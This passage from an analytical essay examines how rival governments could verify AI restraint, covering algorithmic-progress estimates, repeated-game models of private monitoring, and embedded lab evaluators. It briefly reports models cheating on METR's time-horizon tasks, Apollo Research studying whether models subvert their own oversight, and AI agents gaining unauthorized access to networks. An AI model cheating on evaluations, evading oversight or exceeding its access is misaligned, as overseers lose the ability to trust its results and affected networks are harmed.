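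To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe. Three generations of Llama models had enough data and gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate depends heavily on the Llama generation used. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

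The same problem arose with Soviet nuclear yields, where the formula for estimating them depended on which past explosions analysts used to calibrate it. Two governments could apply the same equation to the same public data, but choose different Llama models and disagree by a factor of five about a single year of progress.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of AI ability, the analyst drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and weighting the levels by his own judgment gives about 60. He expected a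 factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

This measures catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the result an overestimate, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. The objection has merit, since developers may need less compute to reach a given score without needing less to reach a given level of ability.

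Some estimates are based on the cost of running a model instead of training it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes the fall in the price of open-weight models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and removes the part of the fall due to better hardware. The remaining improvement is a factor of about 3.2 a year, or 2.5 after averaging with three estimates from training.

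| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Computing power to train to a fixed score on text prediction | 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Same, on a scale combining 38 tests, for the most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Same, for the models with the best methods | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Epoch AI | One analyst's best guess, for all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
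| MIRI | Least computing power yet used to match an existing ability | 16× or 60× | Not given |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly computing power to run a model at a fixed score | 2.5× | Not given |

Differences in these rates compound quickly. If a rival's stock of chips stays fixed for two years, a government that assumes a rate of 3 times a year will conclude that the rival's effective computing power has grown 9-fold, while one that assumes 60 will conclude that it has grown 3,600-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites the same range of 3 to 60 and notes that a cap on training compute would have to fall as methods improved.

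Even the low estimates may be too high. Epoch AI's essay describes researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism of the 2024 paper, whose model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. The essay's author, who worked on the paper, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", though he still thinks severalfold progress each year is likely.

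He also doubts that new algorithms explain most of the gains. Gains of 10 times a year would compound to a millionfold over the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Better training data probably explains much of the improvement. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the computing power. Other gains come from designs whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. A rival that counts chips can partly anticipate those gains, but it has no comparable way to detect better data.

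All these estimates also omit methods that developers have kept secret, because analysts can only include models they know about. A government that wants to estimate undisclosed progress has to extrapolate from known progress.

### How much stays private

Companies published the largest known algorithmic improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computing power. Most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the better balance in 2022.

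That record is partly reassuring, but it also suggests that progress comes in rare jumps, and developers have become more secretive since. If one company made the next jump and kept it to itself, its rivals could not anticipate it from a smooth trend line.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances among the best models mainly to more computing power and only modestly to methods, whether shared or secret. Below the frontier, methods matter more, and some of the gains are proprietary, which suggests that methods spread more slowly than people often assume. On this account, a secret method would usually make existing abilities cheaper for its owner but would seldom produce a large lead without many more chips.

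Outsiders can also watch results instead of methods. If a developer's models suddenly start improving faster, something has changed, even if nobody outside knows what. Ho and colleagues tested this idea on simulated data in which the rate of improvement in AI capabilities doubled. With realistic noise, their method detected the change within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in an average of 38 percent of simulations without any change, and in up to 54 percent under the worst conditions.

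Applied to real data, the method found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. This was just below the alarm threshold of 2, but a government that had set its threshold at 1.9 would have seen an alarm in the same data.

If both governments ran the same program on the same public scores, their alarms would always match. The signal would be public but very noisy. Suppose it replaced the signal in the AI game, so that the chance of a clean reading under mutual restraint fell from 0.9 to 0.62 and the other probabilities stayed the same. The last-reading rule would then deter racing only if δ were above about 0.94, up from 0.53. At δ = 0.95 the average payoff would be 0.80 instead of 1.43, because the two states would spend most of their time responding to false alarms.

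### DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities whose weights anyone could download. A week after that, Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent in a day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

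Anyone could test what DeepSeek's R1 could do, but its implications for China's AI program were not public, because several explanations fitted the same model. DeepSeek might have found better methods, distilled American models, or had more chips than outsiders thought. According to Epoch AI's essay, the episode is less mysterious if software improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation, though distillation does not explain everything about how Chinese models catch up.

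Under an agreement that limited chips, R1's performance would be consistent with compliance if it came from better methods, but would indicate a violation if it came from hidden chips. The Chinese government could have asked DeepSeek which explanation was right, but it could not have known which one American officials believed.

Governments have since begun to test rival models themselves. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, published an evaluation concluding that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The US government had an interest in that result, but because the evaluation was public, the Chinese government could see what the US had officially concluded.

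How quickly others catch up gives a rough idea of how long an advantage lasts. Epoch AI put the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones at about four months in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap among the leading companies was similar on the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the best score rose by 0.55 units a year, so the ten models spanned about four months of progress.

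These gaps start at the leading model's release, so they exclude the time the developer kept the model private, which outsiders can seldom measure.

### One model, several readings

Even evaluators who can run a model may not get a single estimate of its capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

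Suppose an agreement required both states to hold back any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. The two governments could accept all of METR's test results and still disagree about whether GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the limit if they scored its cheating differently. In Mailath and Morris's terms, they would observe the same signal, ω, but interpret it using different functions, f. They could prevent this by agreeing on a scoring rule in advance, as the superpowers eventually agreed on how to convert seismic waves into estimates of nuclear test yields.

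How AI companies rank also depends on the test used. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test with images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. A government worried about automated programming would rank the two companies differently from one worried about image analysis.

Some laboratories publish their own measures of the share of their research that AI systems now lead. Both governments can read these figures the day they appear, so the statements are public. But the laboratory defines the measure, supplies the data and often does the rating, and no outsider has checked the result. A company could exaggerate its progress to attract investors or understate it to avoid regulation, so one government might adjust the figure down while the other adjusts it up.

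### Progress that stays hidden for a known time

In their September 2026 model of two AI firms, Fudenberg and Koh work out how long progress can stay hidden before cooperation fails. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. The safety threshold, the level that safety research can handle, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits forever. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

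Two firms that start level at the threshold can either pace (move together at speed g) or race at speed 1. In the simplest case, the risk is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so pacing is better for both only if λ is at least that large. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a firm would rather stay at the threshold for a while even if its rival never stopped racing.

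In the variant with a fixed lag L, a new system earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once the firm deploys it. When the rival discovers secret racing, it races too. Both firms then move at top speed, so the cheating firm keeps the lead of (1 − g)L that it has built up. A longer lag makes this permanent lead larger and cheating more tempting.

With constant risk, the formula for the payoff from cheating simplifies to

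B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL)) / a + e^(−aL) / c

where a = r − α + βg + λ and c = r − α + β + λ. The first term is the profit made while the rival is still pacing, and the second is the profit from the race that follows. The common pace survives if B(L) is no larger than 1 / (r − g(α − β)), the payoff from pacing.

The next table uses illustrative values per year: α = 0.2, β = 0.1, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
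|---|---|
| 5% or less | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

A one-year lag would destroy cooperation if the yearly risk of an AI disaster were 6 percent, but cooperation could easily survive it if the risk were 9 percent. No one can estimate the risk that precisely, so two governments could agree on how long companies hide their systems and still disagree about whether the delay mattered. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag, for example by placing outside evaluators inside the firms.

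The model behind this result simplifies the real problem in several ways. Both firms face the same fixed lag and know how long it is. The information they eventually get is accurate, and both see the safety threshold exactly, although experts disagree about what safety research can handle. Hidden systems pose no danger until deployment, so the model leaves out accidents with systems that a company uses only internally. Even when pacing is possible, racing by both firms is also an equilibrium, whatever the lag.

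### Late news and disagreeing news

A known delay in detecting breaches harms cooperation much less than disagreement between private readings. In the AI game with δ = 0.8, suppose that every breach becomes public, without error, after a fixed number of periods, and that both states follow grim trigger. A state that races gets 3 a period until its rival responds and 0 after that. With four periods of undetected racing, its average payoff is 3 × (1 − 0.8⁴), or 1.77, which is less than the 2 from restraint. With five periods, the payoff is 2.02, and the agreement fails. The agreement can therefore withstand a delay of up to four periods. But if each state has its own copy of a noisy reading, grim trigger fails however rarely the copies differ.

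Delayed observation preserves common knowledge. In the September model, each firm knows its own past, so it knows exactly what its rival has seen of it and what the rival will see next. When a departure from the pace is revealed, both firms know it has been revealed, and each expects the other to race. There are no false alarms, because a firm that has kept to the pace never produces evidence of a departure.

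Papers, released models and open weights come close to this pattern if developers publish on a regular schedule. Intelligence from informants and departing employees does not, because the side being watched can't tell whether or when its rival learned something.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study news of this second kind in *Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper from July. Two firms advance at the same speed until each stops, and stopping is permanent. Risk comes from pushing the technology further, so it disappears once both have stopped. When a firm stops, its rival finds out after a random delay. Until then, the rival cannot tell whether the other firm is still racing. The firm that stopped doesn't know whether its rival has noticed.

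If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a fixed ceiling, because each knows that stopping there will lead the other to stop. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In one of the paper's examples, the cutoff is an average delay of 15 units of time (for r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25). With a shorter average delay, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium in that example, though each would rather stop second.

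Faster news can also make things worse when the firms distrust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Firms that trust each other a little might agree to stop together on a set date. But if a firm can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it is tempted to keep racing on that date and wait for confirmation.

Suppose in the same example that each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. When news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, stopping together is an equilibrium. When it takes between 0.6 and 2.3, both firms always race. A firm is willing to stop first only when news takes less than 0.6, trusting that a reasonable rival will notice and follow. If each firm puts the chance at 12 percent or more, there is no middle range in which both firms always race.

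It is hard to observe even whether a state has stopped algorithmic research. A state that had ended its search for better training methods would release no new paper or model from that work, and neither would a state that had found a better method and kept it secret.

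## Cooperation on activities that stay private

A state that wanted restraint on algorithmic research would have to act on evidence that its rival cannot see. Game theorists have found ways for players to cooperate under these conditions. In some, the players use strategies that work whatever the other side saw, and in others they tell each other what they saw. Governments could also leave hidden activities out of the agreement and limit only what both can watch.

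### Lotteries that need no shared evidence

In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's plan is a best reply to the other's, whatever signals the other has received, so neither has a reason to deviate even when their signals differ. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, calls this the most commonly used equilibrium in research on private monitoring.

Two states could reach one by using lotteries. Suppose each has its own reading of the rival's program alone, and the two readings err independently. A reading is clean with probability 0.9 if the rival restrained and 0.3 if it raced. With δ = 0.8, let each state follow this rule:

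- While restraining, ignore clean readings. After an alarm, switch to racing with probability 31.25 percent.
- While racing, ignore alarms. After a clean reading, return to restraint with probability 31.25 percent.

If a state follows this rule, its rival can expect an average payoff of 1.83 while the state is restraining and 0.5 while the state is racing. If the rival races, it gains 0.2 today but lowers the probability of a clean reading by 0.6. This lowers the chance that the state will be restraining next period by 0.6 × 0.3125, or 0.1875, for a loss of 0.8 × 0.1875 × 1.33 = 0.2. The gain and loss cancel whether the state is restraining or racing, so the rival does equally well either way and may as well follow the same rule. Two states that start with restraint each average 1.83, although neither ever knows what the other saw.

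The rule works only if the readings single out the rival's conduct. Under the joint reading of the earlier examples, a racing state sees a clean reading with probability 0.3 if its rival restrains and 0.2 if it races. To keep the rival indifferent, the racing state would have to forgive so readily that the rival's payoff from being punished was 2, which is more than its payoff from being trusted.

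In 2002, Piccione and, separately, Ely and Välimäki used equilibria of this kind to prove folk theorems for the prisoners' dilemma with almost-perfect monitoring. Matsushima showed in 2004 that the signals need not be accurate if the players' errors are independent. Sugaya built on the idea to prove his general theorem. In his construction, each player has a generous strategy and a harsh one, and both are best replies at the start of every long review phase. The players use their actions to convey which strategy they have chosen, watch each other for many periods, and use their actions again to report what they saw. Each player then rewards or punishes its rival by changing the probability that it will play the harsh strategy in the next phase.

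Long reviews reduce the losses from false alarms. Over 100 periods of restraint, a state with the readings above would expect about 10 alarms, with a standard deviation of 3. If its rival had raced throughout, it would expect 70. Sufficiently patient states can therefore get close to the full 2 each, compared with 1.83 from the one-period lottery. Sugaya's theorem does not specify how patient they must be. The theorem assumes eight signal values per player in a game of this size, but his proof needs only six.

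### Why the lotteries are fragile

Heller objects that a belief-free equilibrium gives players no positive reason to cooperate. Suppose one state follows the lottery and the other races in every period. The table gives the average payoff to the state in the left-hand column when both states start out trusting.

| | Rival follows the lottery | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the lottery | 1.83 | −0.61 |
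| Always race | 1.83 | 0 |

Always racing does as well as the lottery against the lottery, and better than the lottery against another racer. In any population that contains both strategies, racers therefore do better on average and their strategy spreads. Heller proves a similar result for every belief-free equilibrium of the prisoners' dilemma except the one in which everyone always races. A strategy that races whenever racing is among the best replies can displace the equilibrium strategy, and always racing can then displace that strategy.

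Two governments are not a large population whose members copy successful strategies, though successive governments of one country come closer to that. The underlying weakness affects even a single pair of governments. As with randomized versions of grim trigger, a small payoff shock, such as a lobbying campaign or a bad week in the polls, can determine the choice between restraint and racing.

Sugaya and Takahashi showed in 2013 that, outside special cases, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the monitoring. Heller builds on this result to suggest that constant defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoners' dilemma that survives small changes in both the monitoring and the opponents' behavior. He allows that cooperation can be stable when private signals are closely correlated, as in the bounded-recall equilibria of Mailath and Morris. Kandori found another case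 in 2011, in which each player has to guess only the other's latest signal.

Some evidence also suggests that people do not play this way. Heller cites an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama in which subjects retaliated more severely when monitoring was more accurate, whereas the lottery calls for milder retaliation as accuracy improves. If readings were clean 95 percent of the time after restraint and 5 percent after racing, the lottery's chance of responding to an alarm would fall from 31 percent to 15 percent.

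The lottery also works only if each state knows exactly how patient its rival is, because the rival is indifferent between restraint and racing at only one value of δ. If a state sets its odds for a rival with δ = 0.8 but faces one with δ = 0.85, that rival strictly prefers restraint in every period, even when its own lottery calls for racing, so it never carries out a punishment. A rival with δ = 0.75 would always race.

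In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study which outcomes players can sustain when their strategies cannot depend on the exact discount factor. A Blackwell equilibrium is a single set of strategies that is optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. If players see each other's actions, a folk theorem still holds with a small adjustment. If signals are private and err independently, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in a class of games that includes the prisoners' dilemma is to defect in every round, which for two AI rivals means racing permanently.

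If the two states' monitoring errors are independent, a state that kept its promise learns nothing from its own reading about what its rival saw. It has the same expectation of punishment or trust after an alarm as after a clean reading, so the same plans are best in both cases. It will therefore respond differently to the two readings only if it is indifferent between the responses, and that indifference depends on the exact discount factor.

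Cavounidis and colleagues argue that requiring a strategy to be right at every high δ suits players that stand for groups, such as countries and political parties, because members who differ in patience can all support the same strategy. For example, the ministers in a cabinet may differ in how much they care about the next decade. This is their reply to the possible objection that no pair of governments needs such a strategy.

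The result does not apply to public signals. The last-reading rule passes the test under public monitoring because, with the usual numbers, it works at every δ above about 0.53.

### Telling each other what they saw

In 1998 Compte, and separately Kandori and Matsushima, proved folk theorems for players who observe each other privately but can talk. The players announce what they observed, sometimes after a delay, and base rewards and punishments on these public announcements. As Sugaya points out, antitrust law forbids such talk, so cartels have trouble using this method, but governments are free to talk.

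A state will tell the truth only if it gains nothing by lying. Suppose a state's later payoff falls by a fixed penalty whenever its rival reports an alarm about it. Racing gains the state 1 and raises the chance of an alarm by 0.6, so a penalty of at least 1.67 deters it. If the rival gained what the state lost, it would report an alarm every period. If the penalty also hurt the rival, as joint racing does, the rival would never report one. The theorems avoid both problems by making each state's payoff independent of its own report, which leaves the state indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

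This is why two states have a harder task than three. With two, the fine cannot go to the state that reported the alarm, so its value is lost. Each state restrains, pays 1.67 in the one period out of ten when there is a false alarm, and averages 1.83. With three, state 2 could report on state 1 and state 3 could receive the fine, with the same pattern repeated around the circle. No state's report would then affect its own income. Each state would pay and receive 0.17 a period on average, leaving it with an average of 2.

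Outside observers also help establish who broke the agreement. When the two states rely on a joint reading, they can't tell which of them did, so both have to be punished. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a clean signal is 0.9 when both players cooperate and 0.8 when one defects. In the AI game, with these probabilities, a fine on both states would have to be 10 to deter racing, and false alarms would cut each state's payoff from 2 to 1. If a third state watched each program separately, only the offender would need to be punished. Before his general theorem, Sugaya had proved a folk theorem for the prisoners' dilemma with general private monitoring only for four or more players.

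A third state could also undermine the arrangement by secretly paying state 2 for each alarm it reports about state 1. Few countries have the intelligence services to judge an AI program, and those that do are mostly allied with one side.

Two states without a neutral third party can reduce the losses from false alarms by reporting less often. Suppose each watcher reports every second period and calls for a fine only if it saw an alarm in both periods. If the watched state shows restraint, this happens with probability 0.01. Racing once raises the probability to 0.07, so the fine must be about 16.7 to cancel the gain of 1 from racing (leaving out discounting between the two periods). The expected loss from false fines falls from 0.17 a period to 0.08. But at δ = 0.8 all the future benefits of the agreement are worth only 8, which is too little to support a fine of 16.7. The scheme would need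 a δ of about 0.9. Each state must also not learn its first reading until the second period ends, or it could race in the second period whenever the first reading was clean.

Heller finds these equilibria more stable than the lotteries because players strictly prefer to show restraint when they should and are indifferent only about what they report. That indifference is still a serious problem for intelligence services, because announcing an alarm can reveal an intercept or an informant, and even a small loss of this kind is enough to keep a state silent. A government that wants to blame its rival for domestic reasons is instead tempted to announce an alarm it never had.

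A state can have a strict reason to tell the truth if the two sides' readings are correlated. In the earlier example, each side's analysts misread a common signal 5 percent of the time. If both sides restrained, a state that saw an alarm thinks there is a 66 percent chance that its rival saw one too, while a state with a clean reading puts the chance at 6 percent. A small reward for matching reports would make honesty the best choice after either reading. If errors are independent, the chance is 10 percent after either reading, so no reward can make a state prefer to report "alarm" after one and "clean" after the other.

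Matching rewards also have a weakness, since two states that always said "clean" would match every time. The reward would have to be small next to the loss from unpunished racing, and even then the states could settle into mutual silence. Still, communication can help where signals are partly related. Heller cites a 2016 finding by Awaya and Krishna that, under some plausible kinds of private monitoring, firms that exchange unverifiable messages can sustain more collusion than any silent cartel could.

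### Limiting only what both sides can see

An agreement could instead cover only large data centers and the chips in them, and leave research unrestricted. How much this would weaken the agreement depends on how quickly methods improve. The estimates of algorithmic progress in the previous section include 3-fold and 6-fold a year. Under a fixed cap on computing power, effective computing power (what the chips can achieve with the methods available at the time) would grow 9-fold in two years at the lower rate and 36-fold at the higher.

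The table compares this with no cap, assuming the largest site's computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, as it has since 2024. The last column shows how far a 100 MW limit would have to fall over the two years to keep effective computing power constant if chips did not improve.

| Gain from methods each year | Growth in two years with a cap | Growth in two years without a cap | Limit needed after two years |
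|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9× | 97× | 11 MW |
| 6× | 36× | 390× | 2.8 MW |

A fixed cap therefore removes a factor of about 11 from the growth. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half the growth at the lower rate and two fifths at the higher. If the cap were set in megawatts, more efficient chips would still allow roughly another doubling. A limit that fell fast enough to offset better methods would reach about 10 MW, the size at which satellites can no longer find sites reliably. At the higher rate, this would take about 15 months.

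These sums hold only if a cap would not change the pace of research, but it could speed research up or slow it down. Money and engineers that would have gone into new clusters could go into better methods, and each gain in efficiency would matter more to a company that could not buy more chips. If this raised the yearly gain from 3-fold to 4-fold, two years would bring a 16-fold increase instead of a 9-fold one. But a shortage of chips would limit the large tests that new methods need. If it cut the yearly gain to 2-fold, the two-year increase would be only 4-fold.

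No government has tried such a cap, so the evidence is indirect. The closest case is American export controls, which pushed some of China's computing power out of sight through smuggling and renting abroad. They may also have pushed effort into methods, but DeepSeek's R1 is not clear evidence of this because its success has several possible explanations.

Research can also speed up through a hidden input without a cap. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. Under a cap on new chips, a company could still assign its existing ones to AI systems that do research.

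Leaving research out of the agreement makes it more stable in one way, because a rumor of a secret breakthrough is then not evidence of a violation. The two governments would have to keep to this rule even when a rival's new model was surprisingly good. If either treated strong performance as proof of hidden chips, its judgment of compliance would again depend on private guesses about the other's methods.

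### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories, with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

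Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

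An earlier, separate project shows what a rival would learn from such work. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

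Beijing can read METR's conclusion on the same day as Washington, and each government knows that the other can. Beijing cannot see the evidence, and would have to decide how far to trust an American nonprofit that the company under review chose and supplied with data. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies let it use their models for free. Even with access to the evidence, its estimate was noisy. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about parts of the estimate.

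Sharing conclusions without the underlying evidence might be enough for a restraint agreement. An evaluator could tell both governments whether a laboratory had exceeded an agreed pace without explaining how the laboratory had done it. This would be a joint verdict like an inspection body's, and the company could keep its methods secret. Present evaluators instead assess how dangerous a company's models are. None of their arrangements covers a Chinese laboratory, so Washington gets no comparable assessment in return.

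Publication also takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. A known lag like this does less harm than uncertainty about what the rival has learned, but evaluators' work shortens the lag for a rival only when they publish it.

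OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November. The terms differ between assessors and companies:

| Assessor | Company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Broad risk assessments | Redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months on whether models try to subvert their own oversight | OpenAI chooses the staff and can withhold information |
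| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program does not give them employee-level access. OpenAI says assessors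 can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the assessor considers the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. This right would also be useful to a rival government, which would need to know whether an assessor that reported no problem had looked everywhere or only where OpenAI allowed.

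### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several AI companies presented a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November program supports its commitments under the accord. The accord is voluntary, and Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists funding, access and lines of reporting as open questions.

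A rival government would see the accord and the auditors' names, but not necessarily any results. Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators needs the company's approval to publish, and the pledge, as Anthropic describes it, does not require auditors to publish. If the findings stayed inside the company, the rival would know no more than it did before the audit. If they went only to the US government, they could even widen the information gap between the two sides, because Beijing would have to guess what Washington had learned about American companies.

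The accord also does little to reassure a rival, because its auditors check safety controls, and a company can have excellent controls while developing new systems as fast as it can.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced on 25 September that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which describe the channel in the same way except that the White House refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council to "AI incidents". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose.

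The rival government would certainly see whatever was sent through the incident channel, and the sender would know that it had. Such a message creates common knowledge, which private intelligence does not. The communication theorems depend on similar announcements, but their players report on each other, while each government would mainly use the channel to report on itself.

A self-report is most believable when the sender could have kept quiet. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese network by accident. If Washington calls only after Beijing has noticed, saying it was an accident proves little, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. A call before Beijing has noticed is better evidence of good faith. A government has little reason to report an accident inside a laboratory that harms nobody abroad.

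The governments would also have to learn about incidents themselves. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to systems in either country. As with a limit on data centers, the two sides would disagree most about incidents close to the threshold.

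US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, planned for around 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could help the two governments agree on how to score a released model, but neither would learn anything about models the other kept secret.

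Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Triolo believes the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but how long it lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Either government would also be reluctant to make accusations through it, because doing so could expose its sources.
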